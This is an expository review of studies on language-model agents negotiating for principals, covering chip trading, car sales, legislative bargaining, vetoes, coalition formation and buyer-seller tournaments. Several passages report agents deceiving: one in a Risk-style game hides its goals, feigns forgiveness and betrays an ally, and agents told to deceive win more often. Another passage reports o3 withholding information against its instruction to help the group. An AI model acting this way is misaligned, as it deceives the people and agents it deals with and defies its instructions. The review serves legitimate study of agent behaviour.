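Qian and colleagues also tested o4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which are smaller but newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024. These two models failed in a different way, by trading too little at a time. About 90% of their offers were one chip for one chip, which rarely loses money but rarely earns much. In the example above, A would gain $0.30 from swapping one chip and $3.00 from swapping ten, and it can make only three proposals. Both models earned much less than the humans and GPT-4o.

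Better prompting seems to have fixed much of this. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) used the same game and Gemini-2.5-Flash, with more elaborate instructions. Groups of these agents reached 59.5% of the bound, compared with 53.7% for the earlier human players. The gap isn't large relative to the uncertainty in the two figures, but the model at least matched people this time, so its weak results in the first study evidently didn't reflect a limit on its ability.

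In a later experiment, 243 people used the agent in groups of three. In one condition, it could act as a delegate, trading on a person's behalf. Groups with access to delegates achieved a surplus 8.4 percentage points higher than the earlier human groups, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for testing several conditions. Trades made with AI help typically involved 12 to 13 chips, compared with about 10 for manual trades.

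People who delegated earned an average surplus of 20.1% of the group maximum. This was less than the 21.8% earned by people in the same games who never let the agent propose for them, but more than the 17.9% earned by players in the earlier human groups. The lower figure doesn't show that delegating reduced anyone's surplus, because people chose whether to delegate, and those who declined may have been better traders to begin with. Still, the agent was evidently better at increasing the total surplus than at claiming it for the person it represented.

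Trade size also matters when models imitate people. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, asked newer models to reproduce the human results in the four-colour game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a second sample of humans would score about 100, the models scored 40.5 without a description of the player they were imitating. The most useful single description, which covered the player's tendency to propose large packages of chips, raised the score to 77.5. These scores measure resemblance to people rather than skill, but they suggest that a model's default way of trading is a poor guide to how its principal would trade.

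In supply-chain bargaining, too, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) links greater capability to more surplus and fewer contracts that leave the agent worse off than it would be without a deal.

### Knowing what the other side wants

The players in the chip game may bargain poorly because they don't know each other's values. Romain Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce tested this explanation in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, using a car sale in which a buyer and seller agent negotiate ten terms, including price, model, delivery date and warranty. In some conditions, one or both agents receive a ranked list of what the other side wants. The main experiment used Qwen3-235B, with 100 trials per condition.

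The list came with advice to treat the other side's critical items as leverage, never concede them for free, and offer "JUST ENOUGH" for the other side to accept. The agents understood the information. Their written reasoning usually identified the other side's main priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation, and even agents without the list did so more often than chance.

Yet when only the seller had the list, the buyer benefited. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the agent's ideal deal, the buyer's average payoff rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 22%. If these averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the same study's second experiment, the seller's expected payoff across all talks fell further, from about 0.39 to 0.31.

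The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, while the seller's loss is less than two. Repeating the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 gave almost the same gain for the buyer (0.070) and a smaller loss for the seller (0.016). There is strong evidence that the seller's knowledge helped the buyer, but weaker evidence that it hurt the seller. It didn't give the seller the advantage one would expect from knowing the buyer's priorities.

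To find out why, Cosentino and colleagues checked whether each change of offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted, and whether it also improved the terms that mattered most to the agent itself. A good bargainer would tend to do both at once, for instance by accepting the buyer's preferred model in return for a higher price. When Qwen agents made a concession, their own gain on that turn was typically close to zero or negative. This measure misses any concession that brings a gain several turns later, but the final deals show a similar pattern. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return.

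Opening offers seem to have influenced final prices more than the agents' preferences did. Across 123 sales of the same type of car, the first price either agent named strongly predicted the final price, while the weights the two agents put on price predicted it only weakly. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. They didn't assign the opening prices at random, so something else may have pushed the opening and final prices in the same direction.

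To test whether agents merely forget to ask for something in return, a second experiment required every agent to write down what it would concede and what it would demand before making an offer. When two Qwen agents knew each other's preferences, this raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20% and brought the deals no closer to Pareto efficiency. In one negotiation, the agents made proposals that were individually reasonable but did not move them toward a deal. The buyer offered a larger down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000.

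The prompts limit what these results show about self-interest. They told agents to maximise their own outcome, but also that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal above their walk-away point was better than none. A seller that gives way may be following the instructions to reach a deal rather than failing to maximise its outcome.

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in 720 games. Two agents divided shared resources between their private projects, and both got nothing if together they took more than the supply of any resource. Each model could find the best joint allocation when it worked alone with full information, but pairs of agents overdrew the supply in 15.7% of rounds, often after they had apparently agreed on a split.

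For one pairing, Yao and colleagues revealed both agents' projects from the start. Joint efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, but the share of rounds with the best possible result didn't improve, and the agents became twice as likely to repeat a mediocre allocation. A self-interested agent needn't aim for the best joint result, so some of the shortfall may be rational. Overdrawing is harder to explain as self-interest, because it leaves both sides with nothing.

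### When helping is free

In most bargaining games, agents that withhold information or refuse to help could be serving their own interests. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, used a game that removes this motive. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. A public directory shows who holds what, and agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. There is no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender keeps its own copy.

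Each task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but the prompt tells every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate. The obvious best policy is for agents to ask for everything they need, send whatever others ask for, and submit as soon as possible. An agent that requests pieces in one round can submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that follows this policy finished 204.

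Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each, then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software makes all the requests, any shortfall should come from agents not sharing. When software answers all the requests, any shortfall should come from agents not asking or not submitting. The table shows output as a share of the program's 204 tasks.

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
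|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The stronger o3 did far worse than o3-mini, and a general measure of capability didn't predict the results. With only eight models, though, the test could easily have missed a real relationship. Comparing o3's own results across conditions is more informative. When the software did the sharing for it, o3 reached 95% of the ceiling, so it clearly knew how to ask for pieces and complete tasks.

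Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini held information back. I doubt that o3-mini did. In the ordinary game, it sent 95% as many truthful replies as it received requests, and its output fell only when the software began asking every holder for every missing piece of information. It may have failed to cope with so many requests. The case against o3 is stronger because 39% of its recorded private thoughts involved deliberate withholding or leverage, compared with none for Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one of them, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

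Withholding a piece of information adds nothing to an agent's own revenue, so self-interest gives no direct reason for it. An agent might profit over the game's 20 rounds by trading its information for another agent's, but holding out for a trade worked badly for o3. Its agents finished between three and four tasks each, when free sharing would have given them about 20. They had also been told to care about the group's total, so they were bargaining without a selfish goal, whereas GPT-4o made concessions in the chip game despite having one.

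Small payments raised o3's output more than clearer instructions did. When Yadav and colleagues spelled out the best policy in the prompt, o3's output rose by 83%. When they instead paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, output almost tripled, but it was still only about half that of the simple program.

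## How proposal rights, vetoes and coalitions shape the result

When a group votes on offers, the right to make the offer can be worth more than skill at bargaining. Baron and Ferejohn published the standard model in 1989, and *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (Agranov, 2020) describes it in a survey of later experiments. A committee of *n* members divides a budget of 1. In each round, one member, chosen at random with equal probability, proposes a division. If the proposal gets *q* votes, counting the proposer's own, it passes and the game ends. If it fails, a new round begins, and a payoff in the next round is worth *d* times the same payoff in the current one. The discount factor *d* is 1 for perfectly patient players and smaller when delay makes a payoff worth less.

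### Why the proposer gets two thirds

If players can reward and punish each other for what happened in earlier rounds, almost any division can be an equilibrium, provided that the group is large enough and the players are patient enough. Theorists therefore usually assume stationary strategies, which ignore earlier rounds. The proposer's share then follows in four steps:

1. Before each draw, all members are in the same position. If the first offer always passes and hands out the whole budget, each member expects 1/*n* on average.
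2. A member who helps to defeat an offer can expect 1/*n* in the next round, which is worth *d*/*n* now. Its acceptance threshold is therefore *d*/*n*.
3. The proposer needs *q* − 1 votes besides its own. It picks that many members at random, offers each of them *d*/*n*, offers the others nothing, and keeps 1 − (*q* − 1)*d*/*n*.
4. The proposer's share is at least the *d*/*n* that it could expect after a failed offer. It therefore wants its offer to pass, as the first step assumed.

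Under majority rule with an odd number of members, *q* − 1 is (*n* − 1)/2, so the proposer keeps 1 − *d*(*n* − 1)/(2*n*). For three patient players (*d* = 1), that share is two thirds.

Suppose A, B and C divide 90 points this way, and nobody gets anything until they agree. If A proposes, it keeps 60, gives 30 to B or C, and leaves the other with 0. B refuses less than 30 because it might be the next proposer. In the earlier game with one final offer, B accepted 21, just above its fallback. If all three must agree, A has to give B and C 30 each, which leaves A with 30 and no advantage from proposing. Impatience helps the proposer. When *d* is 0.9, A keeps 63 under majority rule and 36 under unanimity.

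A veto can be worth even more than the right to propose. Keep *d* at 0.9 and let two votes pass an offer, but only if A's is one of them. Let *v* be A's expected share before the draw and *w* that of B and of C. A proposes a third of the time and then keeps 1 − 0.9*w*. Otherwise B or C has to buy A's vote for 0.9*v*. So

*v* = (1 − 0.9*w*)/3 + 2(0.9*v*)/3, with *v* + 2*w* = 1.

The solution is 73% for A and 13% each for B and C. Even when B proposes, A gets 66% of the budget and B keeps 34%. According to Agranov's survey, Kagel, Sung and Winter also found that veto power mattered more than proposal power among people, although veto holders took less than the theory predicts when they proposed.

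### People share more equally

The model predicts the broad pattern of human behaviour. *The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) analysed the data from all majority-rule experiments on the model through 2018. The most common result was a coalition just large enough to win, proposers demanded more than others, and most groups agreed without delay. But people retaliated against proposers whose offers had failed and against those who had supported the offers. Stationary strategies rule out such retaliation, and a proposer who expects it may have reason to ask for less.

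In practice, proposers get much less than the model predicts, and Agranov and colleagues trace part of the gap to the difficulty of the game. They had groups of three people bargain under majority rule for up to one, two or three rounds. In the three-round version closest to Baron and Ferejohn's, the first proposer should keep 67% of the prize. In another version, players learn who the next proposer will be one round ahead, and the first proposer should keep everything. The last proposer can take the whole prize because nobody gets anything if that offer fails. A player who knows that someone else will propose last therefore expects nothing and will accept an offer of nothing in the second round, and the same reasoning applies in the first round.

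At the University of California, Irvine, first proposers whose offers passed kept only 41% to 44% on average in every three-round version, whether or not players knew who would propose next. At Caltech, where students have higher maths scores, they kept about 50%. In one-round games, equal splits, either within the winning pair or among all three players, made up 13% of the accepted first offers at Irvine and 22% at Caltech. In three-round games with a known next proposer, they made up 81% at Irvine and 52% at Caltech. About half of these equal splits at Irvine and more than two thirds at Caltech gave the third player nothing.

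Inequality affected votes in the three-round games, where players found it hard to tell how strong their position was, but had no detectable effect in the one-round games, so a general dislike of inequality can't explain this pattern. Given how people voted at Irvine, a proposer in a three-round game would have earned the most by keeping 51% of the prize. An agent that worked out the equilibrium and demanded the whole prize from these people would usually have lost the vote.

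Communication also changes the shares, and the direction depends on the voting rule. In the experiments that Agranov's survey covers, people under majority rule undercut each other for a place in the coalition by privately telling the proposer how little they would accept, and the proposer's share rose. Under unanimity, people mostly talked in public about fairness, and the shares became more equal.

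The rules may also let another member amend an offer before the vote. In a five-person experiment by Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer, allowing amendments caused considerable delay and reduced the proposer's share. Britz and Gersbach (2026) reworked the theory in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found longer delays and less equal splits than Baron and Ferejohn predicted. The right to amend may therefore protect weaker members less than the original model suggested.

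### A veto without the right to propose

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested voting rules on language models. Three agents each represent a group and have instructions to get the best payoff for it. One of them, the proposer, picks a single final offer from a fixed menu, and all three vote. If the offer fails, every group gets its fallback payoff. In one published case, the menu was as follows:

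| Plan | Proposer | Second party | Third party | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second party | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Unused compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The offer needed unanimous approval. It would have left the second party 9 points worse off, so that party's agent voted no. The other two agents voted yes, but the one refusal blocked the offer, and the parties ended with 41, 42 and 42 points. Either of the two other plans would have left all three parties better off, so every agent would have had a reason to approve it.

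A selfish proposer that thought one step ahead would have chosen the unused compromise, which would have given its group 57, compared with 51 for the requested plan. The proposer instead asked for 77, which could not pass, and ended with 41. Under majority rule, the same offer would have passed by two votes to one and been the proposer's best choice. The proposer therefore misjudged what could pass under the actual rule, much like the greedy proposer in the six-party project game.

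The fixed menu also prevented the parties from transferring points. The failed offer had the highest total on the menu, 181 points. With transfers, the proposer could have given 10 of its 77 points to the second party, and everybody would have gained. Because there was only one offer, the second party's veto was worth far less than in the Baron–Ferejohn game, where a player who refuses may get to propose next. Here the second party saved 9 points by refusing but couldn't put the 58-point plan to a vote.

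Ali first compared the two voting rules with GPT-4.1. In each of 12 games with conflicting interests, the agents bargained over eight plans, only one of which helped everyone. Ali ran each game twice under each rule, once showing the proposer the other agents' messages and once showing only the plans they had named. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 final offers passed, each at one group's expense. Under unanimity, only 2 of 24 passed, both of which helped everyone, so the rule protected the weakest group mostly by preventing deals. Voters under unanimity had little chance to approve the plan that helped everyone, because the other two agents never named it in their 24 counteroffers and the proposers put it to a vote only twice.

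That protection can lower the average score. In the table's example, the offered plan gives each group an average of 60 points, while the fallback gives 42. A principal that didn't know which seat its agent would occupy might prefer majority rule and accept the risk of being the one that loses.

Ali then tried to improve the proposals, using Qwen3-Next-80B and four-plan menus like the one above. In each of 60 games, Ali showed two copies of the proposer the same payoffs, the same request from the party at risk, and the same reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. Ali also showed one copy how many groups would gain under each plan (the last column of the table). This raised the number of mutual-gain agreements from 6 to 31. In 26 games only the copy with the counts got such an agreement, and in one game only the other copy did, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

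The proposer's choice decided every result because the voters behaved predictably. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the party at risk voted down all 83 offers that would have left it with fewer points. That party had also asked for a mutual gain in all 60 games.

However, the counts only brought Qwen to about the level of random choice. Two of the four plans help everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would offer a mutual gain in 30 of 60 games on average. Qwen did so in 31 games with the counts. Without them, it did far worse, because it chose the plan that paid its own group the most in 54 games. In 17 of the 31 successes, Qwen picked the requested plan, although the other compromise paid its own group more. A proposer that worked out which plans could pass and then maximised its payoff would have chosen the other compromise every time. Qwen may simply have treated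 a count of three as a mark of approval. A program that always put the requested plan to a vote would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games.

One model played all three roles in each experiment, and the payoffs were public. Nobody has tested the counts under majority rule, where they might instead help a proposer find a plan that leaves someone out. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a stronger model may not need help to identify which plans can pass.

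### Alliances that nobody enforces

Ali's votes were binding, but many alliances rest on promises that either side can break. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, studied such alliances in a four-player conquest game adapted from the board game Risk. The map has 12 territories, ten of them grouped into four regions. Each player's secret objective is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to succeed wins. Since there are only two diagonals, any two players want either the same regions or entirely different ones, and at least two of the four are always direct rivals.

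Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player adds troops and may attack neighbours, send up to two troops to help an opponent, and open one private conversation of up to eight messages. The two players in a conversation can agree to attack a third player, leave each other alone or share information, but these agreements are not binding.

In one game, the agent playing Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, then allied with both Blue and Green and persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used Blue's support for several more turns, and then won by turning on Blue.

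O'Neill and colleagues recruited 40 people from their university, who played 82 games, each against three agents. They then replayed the same starting positions with agents only, drawn from six models that included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table compares people with the average agent and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players.

| Measure | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
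|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People were tougher negotiators than the agents. They walked away more often and rarely promised troops, though they received such promises about as often. The gap in counteroffers between people and the average agent is just short of statistical significance, but the gap between people and Gemini is clear.

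O'Neill and colleagues also describe people as significantly less reliable partners than agents. Their data support this only for Gemini. The difference of about five points between people and the average agent could easily be chance. The ICML abstract of *Cooperate to Compete* makes a narrower claim, comparing the best human players with the best model.

Gemini won as often as people did, even though it accepted the most offers, promised the most help, and kept the most agreements. Being accommodating evidently didn't prevent it from winning, and the weaker models may have lost for reasons that have little to do with bargaining.

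Over 162 starting positions, an agent with an unmodified prompt won 22.2% of games, compared with 12.3% when it couldn't negotiate. Prompting it to propose deals in its own favour raised its win rate to 30.9%, as did prompting it to ask for more troops. Telling it to use deception when necessary produced the highest rate, 32.7%. Deceptive messages then appeared in 83% of its negotiations, up from 21%, and it kept 62% of its agreements, down from 71%.

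The deception prompt made the difference between winning 36 games and winning 53. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time, but O'Neill and colleagues tested four prompts as well as the ban on negotiating, so the evidence for any single change is moderate. The agents' ordinary prompt may also encourage bad faith, since it labels the negotiating action "collude" and states that deals are non-binding.

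The gain, if real, comes at the other players' expense. Each game has at most one winner, so if all four principals gave their agents the deceptive prompt, the average win rate could not exceed 25%. Each principal would have a reason to use the prompt, and all of them would have less reliable allies as a result.

### What makes a coalition stable

An alliance can also break up without any deceit, because a member finds better partners. A grouping is Nash-stable if no agent would rather switch groups or go it alone, and core-stable if no set of agents could leave together and all do better. When a majority can divide a fixed sum, no division is core-stable, which is why the excluded party in the 90-point game could always break up a deal by offering one of its members more.

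Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied a simpler problem in which agents choose partners for answering questions but do not bargain over shares. A group's value is the average of the highest member score on each of several skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × size^1.3. The members split this value equally.

Even here, a stable grouping may not exist. Suppose there is only one skill, and two agents score 1 and 0.4 on it. They get 0.85 and 0.25 if they work alone, and about 0.32 each if they work together. The weaker agent therefore always gains by joining the stronger one, which always gains by leaving.

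Guo and colleagues prove that a Nash-stable grouping exists under certain conditions. One is that any move that benefits the mover also raises the total value of all the groups. This doesn't hold in the example above. Another is that agents reliably recognise the better group unless the payoffs differ by less than about 0.04 in the paper's setting. The models they measured became unreliable at differences of 0.14 to 0.22, so the guarantee doesn't apply to those models.

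A second theorem gives a minimum probability that inconsistent agents reach a stable grouping. This minimum is the probability that the agents answer every comparison consistently, multiplied by the probability that consistent agents reach a stable grouping. Guo and colleagues calculate a minimum of 35%, but they estimated the second factor, 0.90, from their own experiment. With the 0.38 that their theory guarantees, the minimum drops to about 15%.

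The experiment used six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In each of up to 30 rounds, one agent could change groups. With an ordinary prompt, 41.8% of 400 runs ended in a stable grouping. The share rose to 58.4% when the prompt told agents to reason step by step, and to 73.2% when it also told them to compare skills, costs and payoff per member. Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four to 57.2% with ten.

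Consistency and good judgement rose almost exactly together across the five prompting and decision methods that Guo and colleagues compared, so their data can't establish their claim that consistency matters more for stability.

The test of stability is also weaker than it sounds. The experimenters asked each agent three times whether it would prefer each alternative, and counted a grouping as stable if most answers favoured staying, whether or not those answers were correct. By the study's own formula, all six agents would have done best alone. The first GPT-4 agent, for example, would have earned about 0.57 by itself, while no pair could have earned more than 0.20 per member. The groups nevertheless had 2.1 members on average. An agent that correctly maximised its own payoff would have left, so the 73.2% measures how often agents were content with their groups, even when they would have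 earned more by leaving.

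## Differences that come from the model and from the principal's instructions

Voting rules and proposal rights explain much of who gets what, but agents with the same role and goal still bargain differently. Some of the difference comes from the model and its training, and some from the principal who writes the instructions. Experimenters can separate the two causes by giving several models the same prompt or giving one model prompts from several people.

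Nearly all of this evidence comes from two-party games, where an agent that opens with a steep demand may lose the deal but can't be replaced by another party, as it can under majority rule. When the proposer in the 90-point game needed only one partner, it picked the one that would accept fewer points, so a habit that earns a seller more from a single buyer could get the same agent left out of every coalition. Two-party games also can't show which partners an agent would choose, or whether it would treat a weak party differently if a stronger one might take offence. They are a better guide to votes that need unanimity, where a proposer has to satisfy everyone.

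### Strategic signatures

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) tested whether strong models bargain alike, as they should if better reasoning led every model to the best way of bargaining. They tested six models: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1 and its mini version, GPT-4o, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models played three two-party games from NegotiationArena, an older test suite. In the first, a buyer and a seller haggle over an item without knowing what it is worth to the other. In the second, a proposer holds a stock of resources and bargains over how to split it, and both sides get nothing if they run out of turns. In the third, two agents hold different goods and try to "maximize their total resources" by swapping.

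In the main version of the price game, the item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, so the surplus was 20. Each model played 120 games in each role, 20 against each of the six models, including itself. Claude was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, GPT-4.1 mini did badly as both, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles.

Ríos and colleagues then had models play against themselves with surpluses from 10 to 90, with 20 games at each size. Sellers got the larger share when the surplus was small, and buyers did when it was large. They call the surplus at which the advantage passes from seller to buyer a model's "strategic signature". It was near 50 for Claude and near 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

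They suggest that Gemini puts a higher subjective value on the item when it is selling, but a simpler explanation is that the signature may be little more than a habitual mark-up. At the crossover both sides earn the same, so if every game ends in a deal, the Claude seller earns 25 and the Gemini seller 32.5. Suppose the seller's cost stays at 40 while the buyer's value rises. The seller can't see that value and has little reason to raise its price. If it always sells for 65, it earns 25 whatever the surplus, while the buyer earns 15 from a surplus of 40 and 35 from a surplus of 60. The buyer starts to earn more than the seller once the surplus passes 50, although the seller's behaviour never changes. The signature could also come from the buying side, since a buyer that accepts higher prices would delay the crossover just as a seller that demands them would.

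Ríos and colleagues ran 100 self-play games with Claude and 100 with Gemini, with the seller's cost between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 60 and 80. Opening prices were closely related to final prices, as in the car sales that Cosentino and colleagues studied. When each price was scaled so that the seller's cost was 0 and the buyer's value was 1, the rank correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

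Some of that correlation comes from how the positions are calculated. If a seller always opens at 60 and settles at 50, those prices sit at positions 1.00 and 0.75 when the seller's cost is 20 and the buyer's value is 60, but at 0.50 and 0.25 when the cost is 40 and the value is 80. The two positions rise and fall together even though the opening price has no influence on the final price. The better evidence for anchoring is that most final prices were close to the opening price, which suggests that the buyers didn't bargain very hard.

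Sellers' opening prices also clustered at round numbers, especially 50, even when their costs were quite different. Every buyer in these games valued the item at 60 or more, so a seller that opened at 50 gave away at least 10 points, though it couldn't have known that at the time.

Ríos and colleagues report that some models dominate others. In the splitting game, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 83.35 units on average as proposer against GPT-4.1 mini, a division they describe as asymmetric. Gemini also did best in the swapping game when it moved first. A payoff in that game is the change in the number of items an agent holds, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The game can show which model gives up more items, but no trade can benefit both sides. Ríos and colleagues also write of "strategic equilibria", but "habits" is a safer word because they didn't check whether a model could have earned more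 by playing differently.

### One prompt for five models

A much larger tournament shows more clearly what those habits are. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) paired five models in every combination of buyer and seller, including each model with itself. All 25 pairs bargained over the same 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted a price first, and the two sides had ten rounds. Formal offers were separate from chat messages, so it was always clear whether a price was an offer.

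Both sides could gain from a deal on 400 of the listings. For those listings, the table gives each model's average share of the available surplus, with failed talks counted as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers did better than buyers with every model, probably because sellers named the first price. The choice of model mattered about as much as the role. The best and worst buyers were 25 points apart, and the best and worst sellers were 28 points apart. The average seller got about 25 points more than the average buyer.

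As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost, while the other four models opened at roughly twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up an average of 55% of its remaining margin per round, compared with 43% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. An agent that opens higher than its rival can make larger concessions and still ask for more during most of the negotiation. For example, if the item costs each seller $100, o3 opens at $304 and Gemini at $200, and both concede at exactly these average rates, their prices would be $192 and $157 after one concession, $141 and $132 after two, and about $119 each after three.

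Despite its steep opening offers, o3 closed 95.6% of its sales and 98.0% of its purchases, the highest rate in both roles. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded the fastest and ended its talks soonest, yet it reached agreement in only 86.4% of cases, the lowest rate of any model in either role. It was unremarkable as a seller, so "accommodating" describes only how it buys.

All five models worked from the same prompt template, which advised the agents to open aggressively and pace their concessions. The other models may have been just as willing to open high but slower to act on this advice. When experimenters change the model and keep the instructions fixed, they measure how each model carries out those particular instructions. A prompt without the advice might have produced a different ranking.

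The remaining 200 listings had no price that would have left both sides better off, so the right outcome was no deal. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%. When o3 was also the seller, it never sold at a loss. GPT-4.1's average rate of such sales was only 2.3%, so a principal can lose money this way even with an agent that reliably follows its limits against other opponents.

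Bergemann and colleagues also showed that training can create these habits. They trained two small Qwen3 models on transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their rate of agreement. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 raised the agreement rate again but lost some of the extra surplus. They explain that the reward didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad deal, so the models learned to close deals. The comparison varies the training of the same base models, so it is better evidence of causation than any ranking of commercial models, whose training differs in many unknown ways.

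In December 2026, Yale publicized an analysis of 15,000 negotiations among five "leading" models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). That analysis is almost certainly the one discussed here, and its models all date from 2025. For *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues screened 326 chat models to get a varied pool and ran more than 25,000 negotiations between agents. They also collected 167 human sessions at an elite business school, and they conclude that the best agents perform at the level of MBA students. Any ranking from such a tournament depends on which models are in the pool, so a model that excels at exploiting weak opponents will rank lower as those opponents are removed.

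The stakes for a principal depend on the size of the surplus. In Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a researcher named Pei reports that buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2% more in retail negotiations. This may be compatible with gaps of 25 points in the share of the surplus, because the surplus can be much smaller than the price. If an item sells for about $1,000 and the buyer's limit is $100 above the seller's, 20 points of the surplus come to $20, or 2% of the price.

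### Tough buyers and soft sellers

Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu set a harder problem in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A seller makes goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for $60. Average demand is either 80 or 40 units, and only the buyer knows which. The two bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal. The prompt gives each agent its own discount factor and the other's.

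Liang and Xu tested nine models. They chose a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older "baseline" from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The study covers 9,840 negotiations, but its main rates come from the 2,160 in which each model played itself. Agents reached agreement in 98.9% of these. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory.

The sellers' opening offers explain part of the delay. In theory, a seller that moves first should make an offer designed for the high-demand buyer, who accepts it at once, while a low-demand buyer replies with a smaller order. The models instead opened at an average of 60.5 units, about midway between the 80 that a high-demand buyer wants and the 40 that a low-demand buyer wants. This suits neither buyer, so they haggle.

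Baseline models accepted contracts that lost money in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for flagships. In 109 of the 138 losing contracts, a buyer paid more than its expected revenue. A buyer can make this mistake by assuming it will sell everything it orders. For example, if demand averages 40 units with a standard deviation of 10 and the buyer orders 40, it will sell only about 36 on average, because it has leftovers when demand is low and nothing extra to sell when demand is high. Its expected revenue is about $2,161, but a buyer that assumes it will sell all 40 expects $2,400. It may then agree to pay $2,300 and lose $139 on average.

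The three baselines differ widely around the average of 19.2%. GPT-4o-mini accepted losing contracts in 36.2% of cases, Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 2.9%. Gemini-2.5-Flash is the only one of the three that reasons at length before it answers. Few firms would now choose either of the others for a negotiation, so the problem is mostly historical, at least for sums of this kind.

The division of the surplus varied much more among the strong models. In self-play, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI's three models were all close to their average, but the Qwen models ranged from 53% to 91%, so their average combines quite different behavior.

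When a model bargains against itself, a high buyer's share could come from a tough buyer or a soft seller. Liang and Xu also paired the three flagship models with one another. Together with the self-play results, those games give the buyer's share for all nine pairings, with 240 negotiations in each.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
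| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max got the most of any buyer against every seller, though its lead over Gemini-3-Pro was only about five points when GPT-5.2 was selling. As a seller, Qwen kept the least against every buyer. GPT-5.2 was nearly the opposite, always getting the least as a buyer and usually keeping the most as a seller. Liang and Xu call Gemini the strongest in mixed pairings, where its buyers averaged 67% and Qwen's about 60%. But Gemini's average includes games against Qwen's weak sellers, which Qwen's own buyers faced only in self-play.

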